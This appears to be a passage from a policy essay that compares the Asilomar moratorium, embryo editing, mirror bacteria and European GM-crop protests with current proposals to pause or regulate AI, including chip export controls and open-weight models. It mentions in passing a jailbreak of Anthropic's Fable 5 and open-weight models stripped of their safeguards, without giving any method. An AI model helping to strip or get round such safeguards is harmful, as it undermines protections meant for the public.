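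The restraint has partly held. When these companies started, seven years after He Jiankui's announcement, no other scientist had publicly reported a birth from an edited embryo. National laws, He's imprisonment and the danger of harming a child probably explain much of this.

### Why one pause held and the other did not

Vermeer attributes the success of the first moratorium to four conditions. The research community was small, its members discussed only technical questions of safety, they agreed that the risk deserved attention, and they trusted bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences to organise a response. Embryo editing involved more people, more money and ethical questions they could not agree on.

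A pause that a single violation can break is harder to keep in a larger field. If each of 50 laboratories independently had a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all would comply is about 60%. With 500 laboratories, it is less than 1%. Scientists influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a growing field could become more responsible on average and still be less able to keep a universal pause.

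The other conditions explain less than they seem to. The second attempt had trusted bodies behind it, since respected academies organised the 2015 summit, just as one had appointed Berg's committee. Experts also agreed about safety, and in 2018 almost all of them thought embryo editing was too dangerous to try. If anything, there was more disagreement in 1975, when Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the recommendations.

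The two pauses also differed in their terms, which are easier to control when designing a new pause. The biologists in 1974 gave up a few named experiments for a few months and could expect permission to resume, whereas the 2015 statement asked scientists to wait for a consensus that might never come. Berg added that the recombinant DNA scientists decided before a settled opposition had formed, and he doubted that the same approach could work for disputes full of commercial interests and religious or ethical conflict.

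### Who defined the problem

Blue and Hogan think Asilomar left the public reacting to experts, partly because its agenda was so narrow. Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and biological weapons, subjects in which other citizens had an obvious stake. The experts who set the rules also had careers that depended on the research continuing.

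Berg replied that those questions were still far off, while laboratories were waiting to start potentially dangerous experiments. Many participants came to think that limiting the discussion had been essential. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who had attended the conference, brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar 25 years later. In an article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), he wrote that they agreed the original conference had worked only because the organisers had deliberately confined it to safety. He also warned that the line between basic research and its use on patients had almost disappeared, which makes it harder to discuss safety first and leave the ethics for later.

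The example of the Cambridge board suggests that both sides are partly right. Its members were ordinary residents, yet they agreed on a subject that divided Nobel laureates. They too had to decide only whether the research endangered the city and what precautions it needed. Narrow questions like this probably help people agree, but that is no reason to let only experts answer them.

Blue and Hogan think the 2017 AI meeting dwelt on speculative threats to humanity and neglected harms that people were already suffering, such as discrimination and surveillance. Asilomar in 1975, by contrast, dealt with laboratory accidents, which its participants understood. Several prominent researchers on existing harms, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent from the 2017 meeting. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues objected that its alarming language drew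 attention away from the companies responsible for existing systems. An AI pause would therefore need a narrower purpose to win agreement, but the dispute is partly about what that purpose should be.

### Mirror life

Biologists have recently tried to agree on restraint over mirror bacteria, at a much earlier stage of the research than they did in 1974 with genetic engineering. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it.

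In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules, could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and might spread without limit. Some of the scientists had been working towards making one. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not support attempts to do so, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought building one was at least a decade away.

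Mirror life meets most of the conditions that Vermeer identified. Few laboratories have the skills, the danger is a technical question, and several scientists who knew the work best led the warning. Scientists have also acted long before the danger arrives, a feature that Grace could not find at Asilomar. But giving up an organism that nobody can yet make is a small sacrifice. Decisions about intermediate steps are harder. Mirror-image proteins, for example, could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A stronger test of restraint will come when a laboratory can build most of a mirror cell and could profit from finishing it.

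### Calls to pause or slow AI

AI companies have copied Asilomar's graded containment more readily than its pause. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, with "AI Safety Levels" loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. No leading company agreed to the six-month halt that the Future of Life Institute requested in a letter that year. Vermeer writes that the request was "promptly ignored", even by many who had signed the letter. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter appeared.

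In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that would far surpass people at almost all mental tasks. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about controlling the speed at which AI systems develop better AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), though he opposes a general pause.

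| Proposal | What it would stop or slow | Who would act | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg committee, 1974 | Two types of experiment | Scientists, voluntarily | Until the risks had been assessed, with a meeting early in 1975 |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Companies, or governments if they refused | At least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Whoever could impose a prohibition | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
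| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Automated AI development, once the tools to pace it exist | The US government, working with other countries | No immediate halt |
| Amodei's plan, 2026 | Risky training, and the use of a much stronger model to build the next one | Companies, under a new law | Perhaps 60 to 90 days for each such model |

The 2025 statement is closer to the 2015 position on embryo editing than to Asilomar. Both would keep a prohibition in place until experts consider the technology safe and the public accepts it, and neither specifies who would decide. The 2025 statement is harder to apply because a company may not know that it is developing superintelligence until tests show what the model can do, whereas a doctor knows whether an embryo has been edited before trying to start a pregnancy.

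Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so in that respect AI looks easier to pause than recombinant DNA research was. But those companies would risk far more than Berg's colleagues did, since a delay could lose them customers and investors as well as scientific credit. Outsiders also see less of their work. Berg warned in 2008, as quoted by Blue and Hogan, that it would be too late for this kind of agreement once company scientists "begin to dominate the research enterprise".

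The 2023 letter also went beyond technical issues, raising propaganda, job losses and the replacement of humanity as well as the safety of particular systems. Someone worried about one of these could reasonably think that a six-month pause in training would do nothing to address it. Amodei's narrower plan focuses on dangerous training and on models that speed up the development of their successors.

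AI researchers only partly agree about the risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers led by Grace, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Vermeer thinks a moratorium is unlikely to succeed without more consensus, though a serious accident might create it. But the biologists of 1974 accepted a short delay even though they disagreed about the odds and many thought a disaster very unlikely. AI developers might likewise agree to an easy precaution long before they agree on how dangerous their systems are.

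No organisation in AI is both a trusted scientific body and the source of most research funding, as the NIH was in biology. Governments could put pressure on AI companies instead, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked. Like the 1974 letter, *Pacing the Frontier* came from people who do the work. But Berg's committee could begin by stopping its own experiments, whereas an employee who stops work on a model has little effect unless the company stops too.

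Amodei's waiting period would slow AI development modestly. Suppose a company normally takes six months to go from one much stronger model to the next and can do no useful work on the next one during the wait. Adding 60 to 90 days would stretch each cycle to eight or nine months, slowing progress by a quarter to a third. The slowdown would be smaller if researchers could prepare the next model while they waited. The wait would help only if evaluators could use it to find dangers the company had missed and someone had the authority to act on their findings.

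Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had backed Amodei's earlier call, in September, to slow down, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Critics of Asilomar made much the same charge, with some justification, since many of the biologists hoped that regulating themselves would keep the government from imposing its own rules. Amodei's plan, however, would let the government block a company's training, which is the kind of outside control those biologists were trying to avoid.

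## Public opposition to a new technology

Berg's committee and Amodei's plan both started with people inside the field. Outsiders played a much larger part in Europe's halt on GM crop approvals, helping to turn shoppers, supermarkets and governments against the crops in about three years. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) looked for past protests that had restrained a technology, to learn whether protesters could slow AI. Harrison examined the GM case in most depth, in a separate study based on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six expert historians. The lessons for AI rest on only about ten more hours of work, and Harrison was less confident about them. Harrison also disclosed having taken part in several AI protests.

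### How opinion turned in Europe

Activists had criticised genetic engineering since the 1980s, when most Europeans had barely heard of it. Harrison divides the later history into three stages. Public opinion turned against the technology in 1996 and 1997. Between 1997 and 1999, several governments banned crops that the EU had approved, and the big supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their products. From 1999, the EU as a whole blocked new approvals and tightened its rules.

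Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 53% in Britain, according to the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. Harrison cites these figures but gives 51% for Britain in 1999, a number taken from Mohorčich (2018), *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, where the text and the table disagree.

These percentages leave out about half of the people surveyed. According to Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (2000), interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. The percentages cover only the "decided public", whose four answers fitted one of three common patterns. Respondents counted as opponents only if they called GM food useless, risky and immoral, and said it should not be encouraged.

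| EU public on GM food | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents, as a share of the decided public | 39% | 53% |
| Opponents, as a share of everyone | 20% | 24% |
| Supporters, as a share of everyone | 32% | 21% |
| Everyone else (mixed or missing answers) | 48% | 55% |

Firm opposition to GM food grew by only four points, while support fell by eleven. This left governments with few voters to please by defending it.

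### Mad cows and a cloned sheep

Harrison attributes much of the change to trigger events, incidents that quickly shift public opinion about a technology whether or not they have any logical connection to it. In March 1996, the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef. GM crops reached European shops the same year. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither event was evidence about GM maize or soya, because cattle caught mad cow disease from feed containing the remains of infected animals, and cloning copies an animal's genes without redesigning them.

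Mad cow disease gave people a reason to doubt official reassurance. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and shoppers who had believed them might sensibly be warier the next time. The cloning of Dolly the sheep had more effect on the public's imagination. Gaskell recalls that press coverage moved from scientific triumph to "Hitler's dream" within a day, and to eugenics and designer babies within three days.

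It is hard to say how much any one event mattered. The 1996 survey took place in the autumn, months after the beef announcement, so the rise in opposition from then to 1999 excludes any immediate effect of that news. In the summer of 1996, according to Mohorčich, a tomato paste labelled as made from "genetically altered" tomatoes outsold its competitors in Britain, so mad cow disease alone evidently did not put British shoppers off GM food. The disease probably mattered more once campaigners had an unlabelled product to attack, since Gaskell found that people particularly resented having no choice about what they ate.

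### Why the campaign won

The campaigners had allies in power. Green parties sat in several national governments, and officials in countries such as Austria and Denmark were already wary of genetically modified crops. Mohorčich describes how Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth helped those officials find scientific papers and experts, which they used to object to applications or ask for more data until the approval system stalled. This worked because a government could ban a crop at home, and a few governments together could hold up a decision for the whole EU.

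Campaigners could also influence the market through supermarkets. In March 1998 Iceland, a fairly small British chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, stopped using GM ingredients in its own-brand food. Larger rivals followed within about a year, and Gaskell thinks they did so less for safety than to protect their competitive position. European supermarkets were few and powerful, competed hard on quality, and could easily buy ingredients that were not GM. Seed companies could not reach shoppers without them. In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, Schurman treats the industry's structure as a primary reason for the movement's success. Schurman and Munro's comparison of the British movement with a similar American one, in *Targeting capital*, supports this. The British movement effectively closed the market to GM food, while the American one had a negligible effect.

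The first GM foods also offered shoppers almost no benefit they could notice. Europeans supported GM medicines even when they thought them risky, because they saw a benefit. A later survey, *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006), found that 56% of respondents said they would buy GM food if it were healthier, but only 36% if it were cheaper.

Harrison estimates that the protests raised the probability of the European moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. This is one researcher's judgement, and even if it is right, the other causes could also have had a large effect.

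### Harrison's judgements, three years later

In 2023 Harrison was cautiously hopeful about public opinion. About 45% of Americans worried that AI could cause human extinction, and most supported a pause in some kinds of AI development, but fewer than 0.5% named AI as the most important political issue. General attitudes look similar in 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 68% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI and that 39% expect its effect on the country to be negative, both unchanged since the spring.

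AI now matters more in elections. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters in the November midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. This figure can't be compared with the 0.5%, because a voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue. In a Wisconsin poll that the newspaper also cites, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

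Harrison's view that AI companies were probably lobbying less than the biotechnology industry once did is now out of date. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Elon Musk alone spent $474 million on the 2026 midterms, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), although that money supported Republicans and conservative groups generally as well as candidates who favour AI. Capital B also cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents of data centres by about 100 to 1, but the companies still lost nearly every local vote. Spending may have more effect in a legislature, where lobbyists can work on details that few voters follow.

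Growth in the number of AI users has made the campaigners' task harder. Harrison wrote of hundreds of millions, and more than a billion people now use AI. Someone who stopped eating GM soya gave up nothing noticeable, whereas many people would miss a chatbot they use for work. Harrison responds that a halt to training new models would leave the existing ones in place. People would then lose little at first, but they would also forgo improvements, and the GM surveys suggest that they accept considerable risk when they expect better medicine in return.

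Harrison considered the lack of political allies the main obstacle, because no party in power wanted a pause. Politicians in both American parties now favour limits on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a one-year moratorium on them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) reported in April that Maine's legislature had approved a pause on most data centre construction and that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had argued for regulation. In November, Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. But someone can support these limits without wanting anyone to stop training more capable models.

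AI still has no close equivalent of the supermarkets. Harrison doubted that boycotts would work, because AI companies were not seeking short-term profit, gave many products away and sold to many kinds of customer. The point about profit is weaker now that the companies depend more on subscriptions and advertising. A hospital group or a bank could also threaten to change supplier, as Iceland did. But Iceland could replace GM soya with ordinary soya, whereas a bank that wants AI can only switch to another AI company. Customer pressure is therefore more likely to lead to better safeguards than to a halt in AI development.

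AI has not had an obvious trigger event either. Harrison noted that even the launch of ChatGPT barely changed public sentiment, and suggested that mass redundancies or a strike by safety researchers might do more. Stanford professor Andy Hall expects a "real populist backlash" if unemployment moves by two percentage points and people blame AI, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

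### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) said that all ten states had voted to ban data centres, which is wrong about North Dakota and exaggerates the other results. Many of the measures last only a few months or apply only to large projects, such as those that draw more than 25 megawatts. One of the strictest, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

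Opinion on data centres has moved even faster than opinion on GM food did. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that the share of voters against building them nationwide rose from 14% in March 2025 to 53% in April 2026. Opposition to having one nearby is even higher. In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant there.

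Most opposition to data centres concerns their effects on people nearby rather than AI itself. In the four months when Annenberg found no change in views of AI, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%. *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the researcher Andy Masley reviewed the polls and concluded that people mainly objected to higher electricity bills and noise. In a September poll described in *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (Cawley, 2026), 32% cited water or the environment and 18% cited a general distrust of AI.

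Local nuisance cannot fully explain the opposition. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that only 8% of opponents know of a data centre near them, and Axios reports a Pew finding that living near one makes little difference to people's views. Some opponents who live farther away may be worried about electricity prices, which can rise across a whole region. Others probably see the buildings as a symbol of an industry they dislike. The exit poll cannot be used to separate these groups because it covered AI and data centres together.

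People who live near data centres and people who fear advanced AI want different things. A company that paid for its own power plant and quietened its cooling fans might satisfy its neighbours, but this would not help people who fear what the models could do. Opponents of GM food also had different motives. Gaskell found that the wider public cared about food safety and choice, while some activist groups campaigned on the environment. Keeping GM food out of shops and fields satisfied both groups. A town's limit on data centres satisfies the residents, but the company may build in another state, which does not help those who fear the models.

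### Learning from a mistaken movement

The European protests delayed GM crops that later reviews found to be as safe as conventional ones. In a comment on Harrison's survey, Geoffrey Miller, who supports GM crops, raised the question of why anyone should imitate the protests and suggested judging a movement's strategies separately from its goals. Harrison agreed, adding that ignoring every movement with a bad cause would lose useful evidence about tactics.

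The reply is sound, because a tactic that works for a mistaken cause may also work for a good one, and the case for worrying about AI has to rest on evidence about AI. But for the same reason, campaigners can't treat winning as evidence that they are right. Trigger events are a particularly poor guide, since they can change public opinion even when they have no bearing on the danger. Harrison also advises AI protesters to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, with companies as the villains. That may well attract more people, but supporters who join out of anger at a company have less reason to change their minds when evidence about the risk changes.

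A mistaken policy can also remain in force after the public opposition that led to it has faded. Among Britons who had made up their minds, opposition to GM food fell from 53% in 1999 to 37% in 2002, while the halt on approvals was still in force, then rose to 52% in 2005. In 2010, 66% of Europeans said they were worried about GM ingredients. In 2019, only 27% of those who had heard of any food safety topic listed GM ingredients among their main concerns, according to *Public opinion isn't always as polarized as you think*. The questions differed, so the true decline may be smaller, but the European rules barely changed in those years. The Kansas measure carries a similar risk, because only another public vote can reverse it.

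### Larger commercial and military stakes

AI is also worth far more to companies and governments than GM seed was. Harrison's survey of other protests partly addresses this objection, since it includes those against nuclear weapons and nuclear power. For each case, Harrison estimated how many percentage points the protests added to the probability of the outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protests |
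|---|---|
| Britain adopts stricter climate targets, 2019 | 40 to 70 points |
| Harvard researchers shelve a test of technology to dim sunlight | 30 to 60 |
| Europe halts GM crop approvals | 30 to 50 |
| President Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20 to 40 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10 to 30 |
| Countries ban CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties follow Reagan's move | 5 to 15 |
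| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1 to 15 |
| Countries tighten international limits on CFCs, from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

Harrison concludes that military and commercial interests do not always prevail. But three of the four lowest estimates are for countries giving up nuclear weapons or agreeing to limit them, which supports the objection more than the reply. The estimates are also rough, because Harrison spent only two to four hours on most of the cases. Harrison also chose cases in which protest might have mattered, so the table cannot show how often protests fail.

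The commercial part of the objection is now somewhat weaker. Worldwide sales of GM seed were about $2.3 billion in 1999, while Bove reports that local opposition delayed or blocked 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in early 2026 alone. Large investments evidently do not guarantee permission to build, though they give companies a strong reason to try again elsewhere.

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) argues that American national security will depend on data centres the public does not want. Public First's polling slides, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), describe the strong opposition so far as "uniquely American". US officials can therefore argue that domestic limits would help foreign rivals. European governments did not have this concern when they rejected GM maize, because American harvests did not threaten their security.

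## What regulators can physically reach

American towns could vote on data centres because a data centre needs a site, a power supply and local permission. Each of these is a control point, meaning a physical object, place or organisation through which a regulator can enforce a rule. A government without control points may pass a law it has no way to enforce, although having them doesn't make a technology safe.

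### Control points in the three technologies

Regulators can control genetic engineering at many points. Laboratories depend on funders, who can attach conditions to their grants, as the NIH did in 1976. Seeds pass through companies, ports and fields. Many researchers order synthesised DNA from specialist suppliers, who can check each order against the sequences of dangerous microbes and verify the customer's identity. Heritable editing needs human subjects, and the doctors who treat them can lose their licences. Such checks are far from foolproof, and He Jiankui got past them.

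Social media has fewer physical objects to control, but a handful of companies run the main platforms, and most people get the apps from Apple's or Google's store. In 2024, Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business. TikTok disappeared from both stores for almost a month in early 2025, and returned only after the US attorney general assured Apple and Google in writing that they would not be penalised for carrying it.

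American regulators can easily reach social media companies, but the First Amendment limits what regulators can order the companies to do. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to show as the company's own expression, so a law telling Facebook how to rank political posts would probably fail. The TikTok law survived because the court saw it as a response to foreign control of the app and its data, not to the opinions on it.

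Training a leading AI model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that are hard to hide. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them. But the finished model is a file, and at one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

### Vermeer's four technologies

In a 2024 RAND study, Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of how governments had handled them, and because they differ from one another. Social media is not among them, and the Internet is the closest match. His table compares the features he thinks matter most for governance.

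| Technology | Poses safety or security risks | Dual use (civilian and military) | Hard for newcomers to develop | Has physical assets that can be controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No, at the time of Asilomar | No | Yes |

President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. The last column explains much of this history, because efforts to stop the spread concentrated on things that inspectors could find, such as uranium, test explosions and missiles.

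Vermeer uses encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, as a cautionary example. It was largely a government concern until the 1970s, when academics invented a method that suited commercial use. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but determined users abroad still got it. Supporters of one free program, PGP, printed its source code as a book, which could legally leave the country, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

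The government had lifted most of the controls by about 2000, after free-speech lawsuits and complaints that foreign competitors were taking American companies' customers. The controls also left a security problem, because engineers had built a weaker "export-grade" option into common standards. Researchers were still finding flaws caused by it in 2015.

Vermeer does not give AI a column of its own, because he thinks different kinds of AI will need different treatment. He sets out three scenarios:

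1. The AI could do serious and widespread harm, takes large resources to build and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Nuclear governance is then the best guide, perhaps with an international agency that also shares the benefits, so that other countries need not build their own systems.
2. The AI poses little risk. Governments can then do what they did with the Internet, which was to fund research and leave most of the standards to private bodies.
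3. The AI is dangerous but easy to develop. Vermeer then prefers something like the governance of genetic engineering, in which trusted organisations help researchers agree on norms, and he warns against repeating the encryption controls.

These scenarios are a useful way to sort AI systems, though a model can move from one to another. A leading model belongs in the first while its developer is training it. If the developer publishes the weights, the model may belong in the third within a day, because nobody else has to pay for the training. Falling training costs also move models toward the third scenario, but more slowly.

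Vermeer's advice for the third scenario is also inconsistent. He recommends the methods used to govern genetic engineering for cases where physical control fails, yet his own table lists genetic engineering as having physical assets that can be controlled. The biologists' norms were backed by funders who could withdraw grants and by laboratories that could be inspected, but someone who alters a downloaded model at home has neither a funder nor a laboratory.

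### Was genetic engineering free of military uses?

Vermeer writes that recombinant DNA and heritable editing, unlike AI, are not dual-use technologies. In footnotes to his table, he limits this claim to policy at the time of Asilomar and treats biological weapons as a separate subject, partly because countries have agreed to ban them. This is a fair account of the debate in 1975, because the organisers of Asilomar kept weapons off the agenda and the treaty banning biological weapons took effect a month after the conference.

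But a technique can have military uses even when they are banned. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty, and its five delegates at Asilomar joined the consensus. Meanwhile, its government was building a secret weapons programme, whose scientists later engineered disease-causing bacteria to resist antibiotics. In 1974, Berg's committee had asked biologists to put off almost exactly this kind of experiment.

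Genetic engineering was therefore more like AI than the table suggests. This makes it a less reassuring precedent, because agreement among scientists was enough to govern university laboratories but did not constrain an army.

### Chips rented abroad

Vermeer's other main warning is about rules that depend heavily on controlling the spread of software or model weights. He expects rules on physical assets to work better. The United States tried both kinds in 2026.

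The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting time on chips in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A rule meant to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

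The American limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of a chip's power. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The American limit is therefore low, and a company can't avoid it by splitting the work between linked data centres.

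The rule also covers chips that have already left the country. A data centre abroad needs new permission for chips it has already installed if it starts renting restricted amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Guidance in May was less strict and let genuine operators keep using chips until further notice, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

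Enforcement still depends on paperwork, because an official in Washington can't see who is using a server in Malaysia. Exporters have to ask the data centre about its customers and their owners. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the government presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, which Congress has not passed.

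Under the rule, data centres can still provide computing power to Chinese companies for commercial recommender systems, provided that the companies use it for nothing else and the exporter reports the arrangement. American officials evidently regard the software that ranks a social media feed as a much smaller strategic concern than a model that generates text or code. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also repealed a January 2025 export control on the weights of advanced models. The repeal bears on the comparison with encryption and is consistent with Vermeer's advice.

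The chip rule could slow how quickly laboratories develop future models. Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But regulators cannot use the rule to withdraw a model that Moonshot has already trained.

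### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The American government did get a model withdrawn in June. On the evening of the 12th, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to fewer customers. Officials worried that a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards, might help people find weaknesses in software.

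Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Two weeks later the government let a small group of organisations that defend computer systems use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

As a recall, this was quick and complete. Customers had been sending questions to computers that Anthropic controlled, so they had no copies of the model to return. Vermeer's warning about weights is too broad for a case like this, because a regulator can control weights fairly well as long as one cooperative company has the only copies.

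It is much less clear whether the recall made anyone safer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the jailbreak had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. If so, an attacker could have used one of those models instead. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell which was right.

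The order was also an unusual use of export law. The Commerce Department often sends private letters to chip companies about particular foreign customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic pledged to address security risks and work with officials on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

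### Models that anyone can download

The same order would achieve far less against an open-weight model. In late October 2026, the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

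If officials found a dangerous flaw in Ergo, they could make Amazon take down the download page and stop running the model for customers. They could not delete the copies that other people had made, and Amazon could not repair those copies as it could a model on its own servers. Safeguards would not last either. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reports that thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An American order would have even less effect on Mistral or Moonshot, which are outside the United States.

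People still need chips to run the models they download, but not many. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 would need the memory of at least 13 H100s, and 13 is less than 2% of the number that triggers the November rule. Chip controls can limit who trains such a model and who runs thousands of copies, but they can do little about a small group running a single copy.

Open-weight models also limit what a regulator gains by recalling a closed one. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models. If that still holds, recalling a closed model would keep a dangerous ability off the market for less than a year, until an open-weight model had it too. Even a few months could be valuable if defenders used them to repair vulnerable software.

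The June suspension may also have made open-weight models more attractive. A business that lost Fable 5 without warning has good reason to want a model that nobody can switch off, but nobody can recall such a model either.

Vermeer's warning is therefore right about weights that are already public. If a model's weights are still private, the last good opportunity to control them is when the developer decides whether to publish, so a government that wants to influence that decision has to test the model first. American free-speech law could complicate this. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but whether weights are also protected is unsettled. A court might treat weights differently because programmers exchange ideas by reading source code, but not by reading a trillion numbers.

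### Rivalry between the United States and China

GM crops had little strategic importance. When Europe stopped approving them, the United States treated this as a trade dispute and took it to the WTO. Both governments in the AI contest see the technology as important to military power, so each has to consider what the other will do if it holds back.

Vermeer suspects that a monopoly on leading AI would be as unrealistic as the one the United States sought on nuclear weapons. Congress passed a law in 1946 to keep atomic technology from other countries, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. American policy on AI has been less consistent than talk of a race suggests. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).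 Ten months later it was restricting the rental of chips in Malaysia.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

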